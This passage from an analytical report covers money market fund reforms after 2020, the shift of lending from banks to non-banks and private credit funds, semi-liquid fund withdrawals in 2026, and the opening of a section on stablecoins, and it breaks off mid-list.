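This is strong evidence that the trigger made the run worse, but investors might still have run without it, as they did from prime funds in 2008. The floating price did not prevent the run, although Li and colleagues found no sign that it added to withdrawals. A floating price removes the gain from redeeming at more than market value, but it does not help an investor who fears that the fund will soon run out of cash or have to sell at poor prices.

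Retail investors seem to have had different motives from institutions. Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, found that institutions left early based on funds' fundamentals, while retail investors tended to follow other investors. Prime funds that asset managers run privately, often for the spare cash of their other funds, lost only about 6% of their assets. Investors in these funds have less reason to rush to withdraw, because the same manager often controls their money too.

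No fund imposed a fee or a gate. Only one, Northern Institutional Prime Obligations Portfolio, fell below the 30% trigger, and it closed that July. The rule was meant to give funds a reserve of cash, but managers who wanted to stay above the trigger held on to their liquid assets and sold longer-dated paper into a market with few buyers. Institutional prime funds open to the public sold longer-term securities worth 15% of their assets in March, compared with a monthly average of 4%.

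The Federal Reserve announced another lending facility on 18 March and opened it on 23 March. As in 2008, it lent to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds, and the loans peaked at just over $50 billion. Over the next two weeks, institutional prime funds' daily flows improved by about 1.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues compared these funds with offshore dollar prime funds, which held similar assets and had lost about 25% but could not use the facility. The American funds recovered faster and more fully, so calmer markets alone do not explain the improvement.

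### Swing pricing and the 2023 rule

In December 2021 the SEC proposed removing the gates, raising the liquidity minimums, and requiring institutional prime and tax-exempt funds to use swing pricing, which charges departing investors for the cost of raising cash. Suppose a $10 billion fund faces net withdrawals of $600 million in one day, and selling the same percentage of each holding would cost 0.25%. The fund would cut that day's share price by 0.25%, so departing investors would receive $598.5 million and the remaining investors would not bear the $1.5 million cost.

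Fund companies said money market funds could not operate with swing pricing. Many funds calculate their price several times a day and pay investors the same day, and working out a swing factor each time would slow them down. Some companies also objected that investors buying shares that day would get the lower price too, a discount paid for by those redeeming. Some argued that funds usually meet withdrawals with cash from maturing securities, so they have little cost to pass on.

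Fund managers and their critics disagreed about who had caused the trouble. Several large managers told the SEC that the whole commercial paper market had frozen and that prime funds were not a significant cause. The campaign group Better Markets and some academics blamed the funds for spreading the stress and asked for stronger measures. The SEC accepted that hedge funds and bond funds had also been selling, but concluded that prime funds had added to the pressure.

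The SEC dropped swing pricing from its final rule in July 2023 and adopted a liquidity fee that does nearly the same thing. An institutional prime or tax-exempt fund must charge the fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of its assets. In the example above, the departing investors pay $1.5 million as a separate charge and the share price does not change, so new buyers get no discount. The fund charges nothing if the estimated cost is below 0.01%, and 1% if markets are too disrupted to estimate the cost. Other prime and tax-exempt funds charge a fee only if their boards decide it would benefit the fund.

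The rule also abolished temporary gates, though funds can still stop withdrawals permanently to liquidate. It cut the link between fees and weekly liquid assets, and raised the minimums to 25% for daily liquid assets and 50% for weekly ones. The SEC again considered a capital buffer but did not adopt one.

InvestmentNews' *SEC overhauls money-market fund rules to thwart rapid outflows* reports that three of the five commissioners voted for the rule. Chair Gary Gensler said that fees offered many of the benefits of swing pricing with less operational difficulty. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Finalizes Amendments to Money Market Fund Rules*, Commissioner Hester Peirce objected to imposing one design on every fund, and Commissioner Mark Uyeda feared that a mandatory fee could repeat the mistake of 2014.

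The SEC replied to Uyeda that investors cannot predict when a fund will reach the new trigger, because its net withdrawals each day depend on what hundreds of other investors decide. This is a real improvement on the old trigger, because investors could watch a fund's published weekly liquid assets fall towards 30%, and yesterday's figure was a good guide to today's. But the SEC rejected a higher threshold partly because investors might expect to escape the fee by leaving early enough in a crisis, and the same incentive exists at 5%, though it is weaker. An investor who leaves on a day when net withdrawals are 3% avoids a fee that they might have to pay the next day.

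Several sponsors closed or converted their institutional prime funds before the mandatory fee began in October 2024. An SEC analysis of daily flows between 2016 and 2021 covered an average of 37 institutional prime funds. By November 2025, only 14 were left (SEC monthly statistics, 2025).

### The funds in 2026

Crane Data (2026) reports the SEC's figures for July 2026:

| Type of fund | Assets, $ billion | Share price | Mandatory liquidity fee |
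|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 6,861 | Fixed at $1 | No |
| Prime | 1,370 | Fixed for retail, floating for institutional | Institutional only |
| Tax-exempt | 156 | Fixed for retail, floating for institutional | Institutional only |
| Total | 8,387 | | |

Government funds hold 82% of money market fund assets. The Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade body, uses a narrower count and put the total at $8.08 trillion on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *Money Market Fund Assets Rise $96.74 Billion to $8.08 Trillion* (2026). The institute's *Money Market Fund Holdings* (2026) reports that prime funds held 62.0% of their portfolios in weekly liquid assets at the end of July, well above the 50% minimum.

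The SEC's limits do not apply to private "liquidity funds", which similarly aim for a stable value but may hold longer, riskier or less varied debt. In September 2022, large advisers reported 79 of these funds, with $336 billion. That is small compared with the registered funds, so the reforms do not seem to have moved much money into them. Stablecoin issuers make a similar one-dollar promise under separate rules.

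Money market funds in the euro area were worth roughly €1.8 trillion at the start of 2025. A 2017 European Union regulation lets funds that hold almost only government debt keep a fixed price. One type of fund that holds private debt and serves institutions can also keep a fixed price, as long as market value stays within 0.2% of it. Such a fund must hold 30% in weekly liquid assets. If it falls below that level and investors withdraw more than 10% in a day, its board must consider fees or gates. Many of the offshore dollar funds that lost money in March 2020 were of this type.

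In 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority recommended that the EU remove this link and end the fixed price for funds that hold private debt. The European Commission reviewed the regulation in 2023 and decided against proposing changes. In December 2023, British regulators proposed removing the link from their own rules and raising the minimum share of weekly liquid assets to 50%.

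## Bank lending rules after 2008 and the growth of non-bank lenders

After the financial crisis, regulators made many kinds of lending more expensive for banks, and non-bank lenders took over much of the business. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) reports that their share of new American home loans more than doubled between 2007 and 2017. Their share of syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly to one company, rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014.

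Part of that rise came before the crisis, and the years after it also brought online lending and very low interest rates. Timing alone therefore cannot show how much the rules contributed, so researchers have compared banks, places and loans that the rules affected to different degrees. The main changes were these:

| Change | Lending it made more expensive for banks |
|---|---|
| Consolidation of off-balance-sheet vehicles, 2010 | Credit-card and other consumer loans that banks had moved into such vehicles |
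| Annual stress tests of large banks, from 2011 | Loans likely to lose heavily in a severe recession |
| Basel III, adopted in the United States in 2013 | Any loan a bank keeps, and the business of collecting mortgage payments |
| Leveraged lending guidance, 2013 | Loans to companies that already have heavy debts |

The consolidation rule, which also brought conduits back onto balance sheets, had a small side effect in consumer lending. Seru describes a study by Huan Tang of LendingClub, an online platform where investors fund personal loans. Applications rose by 25% in counties where the rule affected local banks. The additional requests totaled $1,108 per thousand inhabitants.

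### Home loans

In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues used three kinds of pressure on banks that varied by county. Banks in some counties needed to rebuild more capital. Banks in others held many mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments for a fee, and which Basel III made harder to count as capital. The third pressure was lawsuits over conduct before and during the crisis. These fell mainly on banks because many of the largest non-bank lenders had closed.

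In an early version of their results, Buchak and colleagues found that the non-bank share rose 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average lawsuit exposure than in one with none. When they controlled for big banks' market share in each county, the estimate fell to about 2.3 points. Big banks were the main targets of the lawsuits, so this adjustment may remove some of the real effect, but they may also have pulled back for other reasons.

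"Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks" uses a model to estimate how much regulation and technology each contributed to non-bank growth nationally. In the model, banks, ordinary non-banks and online lenders compete on interest rates and convenience. Ordinary non-banks charged about the same as banks and still gained customers, so the model attributes their gains to a growing regulatory burden on banks. Online lenders grew despite charging more than other non-banks, which the model attributes to better service. To separate the two effects, the researchers let either regulation or technology change while holding the other at its 2008 level. The 2017 draft attributed 55% of non-bank growth to regulation and 35% to technology, and the 2018 article about 60% and 30%. Seru, a co-author, later put the split at roughly two-thirds regulation and one-third technology.

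These percentages are less reliable than the county comparisons. The model estimates the regulatory burden indirectly, from the customers that banks lost without being undercut on price, so anything else that made banks less willing to lend would also raise the estimate. The estimated burden did rise sharply after 2011, when many of the new rules arrived.

Sarto and Wang (2023) propose a different cause, the long fall in interest rates. Suppose the market rate is 5% and a bank pays 2% on deposits. The bank can fund a mortgage 3 percentage points more cheaply than a non-bank that borrows in the market. If the market rate drops to 1% and deposits pay 0.25%, the advantage is only 0.75 points. Sarto and Wang argue that the resulting fall in profits slowed banks' growth and led them to close branches, while non-banks gained market share.

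Non-banks also needed someone to buy their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages up to a size limit ($453,100 in most areas in 2018) and guarantee investors against default. Lenders usually have to keep larger "jumbo" mortgages. Non-banks gained a large share of the market below the limit, but banks' share of jumbo lending stayed fairly stable, even though capital requirements most affect the loans that banks keep. Tougher rules moved business out of banks mainly where government-backed buyers let non-banks lend without deposits or much capital. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took on the default risk of those loans whether a bank or a non-bank had made them.

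### Banks that sold company loans

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studies syndicated loans using a confidential federal register that tracked who held each share from 1993 to 2014. It compares banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. A borrower in trouble gives all of these banks the same reason to sell, so if only the banks with less capital sell, the borrower cannot be the explanation.

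Banks with less capital sold more loans, especially when markets were under stress. They were most likely to sell loans that had stopped performing, which carry higher risk weights. The non-bank share of a loan averaged about 23%, and it was 3.25 percentage points higher when the capital of the loan's banks was one standard deviation lower.

Weak banks might differ from strong ones in ways the register does not show, so Irani and colleagues also used details of the American version of Basel III that banks had not expected. These details left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company lending. Those banks, too, sold more loans, and non-banks bought them.

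This is good evidence that a shortage of capital moves loans out of banks, but it does not show how much of the market's growth came from such shortages. Non-banks, particularly investment funds and collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), had already sped up their buying in the early 2000s. CLOs are vehicles that buy company loans and sell claims on them.

Unlike the sponsors of conduits, the banks in this study passed on the risk by selling loans to unaffiliated buyers, who bore any losses. This made credit less reliable for borrowers. In 2008, loans held by non-banks with easily withdrawn funding, such as hedge funds and securities dealers, were less likely to be renewed. Loans with a larger non-bank share also fell further in price.

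### The leveraged lending guidance

In March 2013 the three federal bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have large debts. They were especially concerned about debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A company with $50 million of earnings on this measure and $350 million of debt would have a ratio of seven. A bank could still lend to it, but examiners might criticise the loan. The guidance did not apply to non-banks.

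Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, examined who made leveraged loans before and after the guidance. The banks that cut back were the large, closely supervised ones, and they did so only after supervisors clarified the guidance in November 2014. Leveraged lending then moved to non-banks. The timing and the difference between lenders point to supervision as the cause, because there is no reason a general loss of interest in risky loans would have begun only after the clarifications or affected mainly these banks.

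Kim and colleagues found that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. Banks that had stopped lending to indebted companies may therefore have been financing the same companies indirectly, through the non-banks. Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks lent on looser terms than banks.

### Lending to the fund or to its borrower

Private credit funds are often said to benefit from higher bank capital requirements. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said of one proposed increase that private credit firms were "dancing in the streets". The usual explanation is that funds can lend with less capital than banks and so undercut them.

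*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024) found that business development companies, American investment funds that lend mostly to private businesses, are much better capitalised than banks. The paper studied 111 of these funds, which publish their accounts every quarter. Under the bank rules, the median fund would have had a capital ratio of 36% at the end of 2024, compared with 13% at large banks. In a simulated recession modelled on the Federal Reserve's stress test, only one fund fell below the 4.5% minimum for banks. Business development companies hold only about a fifth of private credit assets, but fund managers report similar levels of borrowing at other private credit funds.

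Capital rules still affect what banks do, because they make it attractive to lend to a fund rather than to the fund's borrowers. The table applies the assumptions of Chernenko and colleagues, based on late-2024 interest rates, to $100 of lending:

| | Loan to a mid-sized company | Loan to a private credit fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | $11.03 | $7.18 |
| Expected losses | $1.60 | $0.01 |
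| Operating costs | $1.38 | $0.20 |
| Risk weight | 100% | 20% |
| Capital, at 20% of risk-weighted assets | $20.00 | $4.00 |
| Interest on the bank's own debt, at 5.63% | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| Profit after 25% tax | $2.66 | $1.17 |
| Return on capital | 13.3% | 29.3% |

The loan to the company makes more than twice the profit but requires five times the capital. The loan to the fund earns a higher return on capital because of its lower risk weight. With a 100% risk weight, it would return only 9.2%.

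The loan to the fund gets the lower risk weight because the capital rules treat it as a securitisation with a thick layer of protection beneath it. The fund puts its loans into a separate company, which typically borrows about $65 from the bank for every $100 of good-quality loans, and the fund's investors take the first $35 of losses. The bank also holds $2.60 of capital against its $65, so $37.60 is available to absorb losses on each $100 of loans, compared with $20 if the bank had made the loans itself. Unlike the low capital charge on a conduit's sponsor, the lower weight here reflects a real difference in risk, so this is at most a weak case of regulatory arbitrage.

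Large banks including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also manage private credit funds, although a bank can usually borrow more cheaply than a fund. One reason they use funds is that equity costs a bank more, because a bank pays corporate tax on the profits that go to its shareholders, while a fund generally pays none if it distributes its income.

If banks' funding advantage is large, tax alone does not explain the choice to manage a fund rather than lend from a bank's balance sheet. Chernenko and colleagues calculate that if a bank can borrow one percentage point more cheaply than a fund, managing a fund is more profitable only if balance-sheet lending would cost at least 0.43 points a year more to run. With an advantage of 1.55 points, the extra cost would have to be at least 0.87 points, or 63% more than they estimate private credit managers spend. They suggest that dealing with bank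 supervisors accounts for much of this cost, and call the result "supervisory arbitrage". They infer the cost from what banks do and do not measure it directly.

An earlier study by Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier of mid-sized listed companies supports the emphasis on supervision. It found that companies with negative earnings were about 35 percentage points less likely to borrow from banks than from non-banks. According to *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers* (2026), a survey of the research, the study attributed two-thirds of non-bank lending to regulatory constraints on banks. This result is compatible with the finding on fund capital if the constraint that matters is pressure from examiners to avoid companies with negative earnings.

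### Faster loans, new borrowers and demand for yield

Some borrowers would have left banks under any rules. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018) found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* that online lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders, with no increase in defaults. Online lenders' market share grew from 2% to 8% between 2010 and 2016. Buchak and colleagues found that these lenders charged slightly more than banks, so customers were willing to pay for the convenience. Companies have similar reasons to use private credit. Global Finance's *Banks And Private Credit* lists speed, flexibility and confidentiality among them.

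Private credit funds also serve companies that banks have rarely wanted to lend to. They specialise in businesses owned by private equity firms, often with few buildings or machines to offer as collateral. Some are software companies with steady subscription income but little or no profit. One Goldman Sachs fund had about 20% of its portfolio in companies whose earnings it considered a poor guide to credit risk. Where banks would not have made such loans even in 2005, the 2013 guidance did not cause the lending to move to funds. But it did discourage banks from learning to make these loans, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of banks' existing reluctance.

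Investors' appetite for yield is even harder to measure. Private credit loans paid about 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate in late 2024, which appeals to pension funds and endowments that can leave their money invested for years. Chernenko and colleagues mention that these margins have been falling. If private credit had grown mainly because banks retreated, borrowers should have had fewer lenders to choose from and margins should have risen. Falling margins fit better with investors supplying money faster than companies wanted to borrow it, although competition from other loan markets could also have lowered them.

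### Looser guidance and new capital proposals

The leveraged lending guidance lost force after 2017, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule that regulators should have submitted to Congress. In December 2025, two of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew from it. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks' parent companies, did not. If supervision was the reason banks avoided lending to indebted companies, some of this lending should now return to banks.

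Capital rules may have the opposite effect. In March 2026 regulators were working on requirements meant to encourage bank lending, but PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they could also help private credit. A bank's choice between lending to a company and lending to a fund depends on the gap between the two risk weights. A 2023 proposal would have lowered the minimum weight for securitisations from 20% to 15%. In the example above, that would raise the return on lending to a fund from 29.3% to 37.7%, unless the leverage ratio required more capital. For the company loan to match even the current 29.3%, its risk weight would have to fall from 100% to about 36%.

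## Private credit funds and their ties to banks and insurers

American private credit funds and similar vehicles held about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from about $240 billion in 2012, according to the Federal Reserve study *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles* (Stefanescu, 2026). Bank rules explain part of this growth, but borrowers' needs also changed. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) finds that private credit helped pay for the shift to digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets.

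### How a fund lends

A typical fund is a partnership. The manager finds and monitors the loans and contributes a little of the money. Pension funds, insurers and endowments supply the rest and leave the decisions to the manager. With illustrative numbers, the fund works like this:

1. Investors commit $700 million. They pay nothing yet, but must send money when the manager calls for it.
2. The manager finds a company that needs $50 million. The fund borrows that sum from a bank against the investors' promises, makes the loan and repays the bank when the investors' money arrives.
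3. Once the fund owns loans, it can borrow against them too. It raises $300 million from a bank in this way and ends up with $1 billion of loans.
4. Companies repay their loans after about five years. The fund then repays the bank, returns the investors' money and eventually closes.

In a good year, the fund's income might look like this:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interest from companies, 10% of $1 billion | 100.0 |
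| Interest to the bank, 7% of $300 million | −21.0 |
| Management fee, 1.25% of assets | −12.5 |
| Performance fee, 12.5% of the remaining profit | −8.3 |
| Left for investors | 58.2 |

Investors earn 8.3% on their $700 million. If the fund loses $50 million on bad loans, they earn only 2.4%, and the manager normally gets no performance fee. The bank loses nothing unless the loans lose more than 70% of their value.

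Most of these loans never trade, so the manager estimates their value, often with help from an outside valuation firm. A high estimate can increase the manager's fees and make it easier to raise the next fund. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* (Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2026) describes a February 2026 case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Madison Capital Funding sold loans to funds it managed without taking reasonable steps to ensure a fair price. Valuations matter more when some investors can cash out before others. If investors cannot leave early, they eventually receive whatever the borrowers repay, however optimistic the estimates were.

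### Quarterly withdrawals and the 5% cap

Semi-liquid funds offer to buy back investors' shares every quarter at the manager's estimate of their value, usually up to 5% of the shares outstanding. Financial advisers sell these funds to individuals, and many of the funds are business development companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange. *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026) puts the sector's assets at more than $300 billion. *Semi-liquid structures* (Gilmore, 2026) reports that direct-lending funds with no fixed end date, a closely related group, grew from $63.6 billion in 2022 to over $209 billion in 2025.

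If investors ask for more than the cap, the fund usually pays each of them the same fraction of their request:

| Shares investors ask to sell | Shares the fund buys | Paid to an investor who asks for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | $100,000 |
| 10% | 5% | $50,000 |
| 20% | 5% | $25,000 |

An investor whose request is only partly filled has to ask again for the rest next quarter. If the holders of 10% of the shares want to leave and nobody joins them, they are all out by the third quarter. If a third want to leave, it takes about two years. Investors who expect rationing may also ask for more than they want. Someone who needs $50,000 and expects to receive half of any request has a reason to ask for $100,000, so requests can overstate how much investors want to withdraw.

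The redemption cap slows a run and gives the manager time to correct the share price, but investors who leave before the correction still gain at the expense of those who stay. Suppose a manager values shares at $1 when the loans behind each one are worth 95 cents. If investors redeem 5% of the shares every quarter for two years at the full dollar, about a third of the shares are gone, and the loans behind each remaining share are worth only 92.5 cents. In a money market fund with the same gap, investors could have redeemed that many shares on the first day.

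### The withdrawals of 2026

Many semi-liquid funds reached their caps on withdrawals in 2026. Kelly (2026), in *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line*, reports that investors were worried about several large bankruptcies in 2025 and about the funds' loans to technology companies that advances in AI might harm. Investors redeemed $12.7 billion from unlisted business development companies in the first half of the year. Thomadakis (2026), of the European Capital Markets Institute, cites reports that BlackRock and Blue Owl limited withdrawals. In the second quarter, investors in BCRED, Blackstone's $79 billion private credit fund, asked to sell about 10% of its shares. Kilgour (2026), in *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?*, notes that the fund bought back only 5%.

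The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall* summarises figures from Goldstein and Zeng's research on 52 semi-liquid private credit funds. In the second quarter of 2026, the funds as a group paid out more in redemptions than they raised from new investors, for the first time. They left $10.7 billion of redemption requests unpaid.

Fang and colleagues find that cash and loan repayments are not enough to meet 5% redemptions quarter after quarter. New investors also stop arriving when existing ones want to leave. Funds make up the difference by selling loans, borrowing or paying late, and the investors who stay bear the cost. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors, $50 of bank debt and $150 of loans. If it borrows to meet 5% redemptions for four quarters, its debt rises to about $69 and investors' money falls to about $81. A 10% loss on the loans would then cost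 the remaining investors 18% of their money, compared with 15% before the redemptions.

The researchers also compared funds by their exposure to software companies. Evidence Investor reports that flows into funds with more software loans weakened after concerns about that industry emerged around the second quarter of 2025. This shows that investors respond to bad news about a fund's loans, but it does not by itself show that they were racing one another to redeem, since an investor who expected losses on software loans would have wanted to leave anyway. The evidence on how funds paid for redemptions is a better reason to expect a race.

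The fund industry regards the caps as a success. ICI's *Private Credit Funds Are Working Precisely As Designed To* argues that a fund offering cash on demand would have to hold many more publicly traded securities, and so would be a different product. The caps spared funds from having to sell up to 10% of their loans in a single quarter. But they protect investors only if the investors understood that they might have to wait. Kelly quotes an industry executive who said that some clients could not get their money out for two years. Fund managers expect requests to fall below 5% in the first half of 2027, although they have an interest in sounding confident.

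### Have the risks left the banks?

Semi-liquid funds are still a minority of the industry. Matvos and colleagues studied 1,267 private credit funds from 2000 to 2024, most of which locked up investors' money. Investors' equity usually made up 65% to 80% of a fund's assets, compared with about 10% at American banks. Funds that had closed lasted 11.6 years on average, while their investments lasted about five. A fund that locks up money has little reason to sell loans in a hurry, because its investors cannot withdraw on demand and most of its loans mature before it has to close.

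Losses were also modest. Investors earned an average of 9.6% a year after fees, and a fund at the fifth percentile lost 3.8% a year. Funds that had sold or collected all their loans averaged slightly more, at 9.9%, so inflated valuations do not explain the returns. This fits the earlier finding that business development companies have far more capital than banks. However, much of the industry's growth came in years when few companies defaulted, so it has only a short record in deep recessions.

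Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman (2024), in *Transformation of Risks across Banks and NBFIs*, argue that banks are still involved in this lending, even though the funds borrow little. Banks have replaced loans to companies with senior loans and credit lines to the non-banks that now make those loans. The non-bank takes the first losses, and the bank promises cash when the non-bank needs it. In one of their examples, BCRED, the fund's subsidiaries had 19 secured credit facilities at the end of 2022, and 13 banks provided 98% of the money committed. Drawings on these facilities made up about half of the fund's debt.

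American banks' loans to non-bank financial firms reached $1.97 trillion in April 2026, 27% more than a year earlier (Federal Reserve, 2026). These loans grew by about 23% a year between 2010 and 2025, while all bank loans grew by about 4%. ABA Banking Journal (2026) attributes some of the growth to reclassification. Banks reclassified more loans in the second quarter of 2026, according to notes in the Federal Reserve's *Assets and Liabilities of Commercial Banks in the United States*. The total also includes loans to mortgage lenders and consumer finance companies, so only part of it funds private credit. Large banks' lending to private equity funds, which mostly buy companies, had reached $239 billion by October (Buttle, 2026).

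Credit lines expose banks to risk even before borrowers use them. SFA's *Bank Lending NBFIs and the Changing Architecture of Credit* (2025) estimates banks' credit lines to non-banks at about 3% of American GDP, or very roughly $900 billion, and warns that many borrowers could draw on them at once. At large banks, non-banks' share of unused credit lines rose from about 15% in 2013 to 22% in 2024. Their share of the money that companies and non-banks drew rose from about 55% in mid-2013 to 85% at the end of 2023.

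Suppose a bank has promised $10 billion of credit lines to funds, which normally use $4 billion. In a panic they draw the other $6 billion, and the bank has to find that cash when markets are least willing to lend. It can usually do so because insured depositors stay put, nervous savers move money into banks, and it can borrow from the central bank. The funds therefore benefit indirectly from the safety net, as conduits did when banks guaranteed their commercial paper. Cetorelli (2026) describes this exchange in *Regulation and the Boundaries of the Banking Firm* as credit risk moving to non-banks and liquidity risk moving to banks.

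AIMA, a trade body for hedge fund and private credit managers, objects that this case for greater regulation relies on bank reporting data and a few earlier papers. The data show that banks are exposed, but not how much they would lose. Matvos and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that banks would lose very little on secured loans to well-capitalised funds. The risk that funds will suddenly need cash is harder to dismiss, because many funds in their sample did not report whether they used credit lines, and the sample leaves out many of the semi-liquid vehicles that may need to borrow to pay departing investors. Matvos and colleagues accept that credit lines meant for short-term use could become long-term debt in a crisis, and that banks might rescue affiliated funds to protect their own reputations, as Citigroup did with its SIVs.

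Some risk has moved from banks to non-bank subsidiaries of the same group. Cetorelli estimates that banking groups own about a quarter of American non-bank assets. He and Kundu found that after Basel III, parent companies moved equity from their non-bank subsidiaries to their banks. The banks became better capitalised, but the groups as a whole did not, and the non-bank subsidiaries made riskier loans with less capital behind them. In a simulated crisis like the one in 2008, supporting those subsidiaries would exhaust the capital buffers of 4% to 6% of groups.

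### Life insurers, private ratings and Bermuda

Insurers invest in private credit funds, and several large fund managers also own insurers. Apollo owns Athene, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. Both insurers sell annuities, which are contracts that turn a saver's money into future income. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The Transformation Of Corporate Credit* puts the assets of American life insurers owned fully or partly by private capital firms at $600 billion, or 11% of the industry.

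Annuity holders usually pay a penalty if they withdraw early, so an insurer can hold a five-year loan more safely than a bank funded by deposits can. A private credit manager that invests an insurer's money gains a steady supply of funds on which to earn fees. But the manager also has a conflict of interest, because the insurer may buy loans that the manager arranged and needs to sell.

An American life insurer's capital requirement depends on the ratings of its investments. Before adjustments for tax and diversification, the basic charge is about 1.5% for a mid-BBB bond and about 4.5% for a mid-BB bond. If an insurer holds $100 million of a company's debt, the better rating cuts the requirement from $4.5 million to $1.5 million. The insurer can obtain a private rating, which the agency shows to investors and regulators but does not publish. Private companies have good reasons to keep their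 accounts confidential, but an insurer that shops for a generous rating gets a lower capital charge on the same debt, which is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage.

A study by staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators, found that private ratings were on average more than two notches higher than the staff's own assessments. The association later withdrew the study. Annuity holders, unlike a fund's investors, did not agree to bear losses on private loans. If an insurer fails, state guarantee schemes, funded by levies on other insurers, typically cover up to $250,000 of an annuity.

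Insurers can also pass annuities to a reinsurer in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, often one with the same owner. Bermuda's rules can let a reinsurer value its promises using the yield on the assets that back them. A promise to pay $100 in ten years counts as a debt of $67.56 at a yield of 4%, but only $58.54 at 5.5%. Holding higher-yielding private loans can therefore reduce the recorded debt by about $9 without changing the promise. Insurers also reinsure offshore for tax reasons and to gain access to outside investors' capital. Starting with accounts for the end of 2025, American regulators require life insurers to test whether the assets behind large reinsurance deals would be enough to cover the promises.

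### First Brands, Tricolor and the losses so far

Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 prompted much of the recent alarm. One of the companies, Tricolor, sold used cars to people with poor credit and borrowed from banks against the loans it made to them. Prosecutors allege that it pledged the same loans to more than one lender. JPMorgan Chase lost $170 million, in a quarter when it earned $14.4 billion. Fifth Third, a much smaller bank, lost a similar amount.

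First Brands, a maker of car parts, failed with more than $10 billion of debt. It had borrowed mainly through syndicated loans rather than from private credit funds, but had also raised money against its customers' unpaid invoices, and creditors alleged that it had used some invoices more than once. Funds run by Jefferies and UBS were among those exposed. The failure showed how hard it is for lenders to check collateral when a borrower has many separate sources of finance.

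Banks have lost money on lending to non-banks. Their losses on the car lender Tricolor came from alleged fraud, not from private credit funds defaulting on their credit lines, and were small enough for ordinary earnings to absorb.

Defaults among private credit borrowers rose in the third quarter of 2026. Noto (2026), in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*, reports these rates from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey:

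| Measure | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loan principal | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Share of borrowers | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Share of principal, companies earning under $100 million | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of borrowers, companies earning under $100 million | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The default rate by number of borrowers is higher because small companies default more often and owe less. Houlihan Lokey's figures include breaches of covenants, which are loan conditions such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. These breaches accounted for about 98% of the third-quarter increase, so missed payments hardly rose. Lenders often resolve a breach by changing the loan's terms, without taking a loss. But they can also keep a struggling company out of the missed-payment figures by letting it add unpaid interest to its debt.

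In its October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund tested what would happen to banks if non-banks drew their credit lines in full and lending to them became riskier. Capital ratios would fall by more than one percentage point at banks holding about 10% of American bank assets and 30% of European bank assets. That would be a serious loss of capital, but it would not threaten the survival of most banks.

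Authorities still have little information about the funds themselves. The Financial Stability Board found in its 2025 monitoring exercise that official statistics often do not identify private credit separately. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in October 2026 that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, but that more information was needed (Volkova, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*, 2026). The Federal Reserve Banks of Dallas and New York planned a pilot survey of the market for late 2026 (PYMNTS, *Federal Reserve Readies Pilot Survey to Gauge Private Credit Markets*, 2026).

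The Bank of England began a more ambitious exercise in December 2025, asking private equity and private credit managers, and the banks and institutional investors that finance them, how they would act in a severe global recession. Their combined responses could show, for instance, whether funds expect to draw on credit lines that banks would be trying to cut. The Bank planned to publish its final report in early 2027.

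## Stablecoins and crypto lenders

Private credit funds took over some of banks' lending, while stablecoins and crypto lenders compete with banks for deposits. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and holders can send it to each other at any hour without a bank. Until 2025, the United States had no federal law specifically for stablecoin issuers. State regulators supervised most American issuers as money transmitters, a category that includes wire-transfer firms.

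The basic American leverage ratio requires banks to fund at least 4% of their total assets with capital. A bank that issued $10 billion of coins would have needed about $400 million from shareholders. If equity costs six percentage points more than debt, the requirement would have added $24 million a year to the bank's funding costs, before deposit insurance and supervision.

### How a coin stays near one dollar

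The American company Circle issues USDC, the second-largest stablecoin after Tether's USDT. With illustrative numbers, such a coin works like this:

1. A trading firm with an account at Circle sends it $10 million. Circle creates 10 million coins and gives them to the firm.
2. Circle puts the money into Treasury bills, repos and bank deposits, and keeps the interest.
3. The trading firm sells the coins on an exchange, mostly to people who want to buy other crypto-assets.
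4. Holders who want dollars sell their coins on the exchange. Suppose this pushes the price down to 99 cents.
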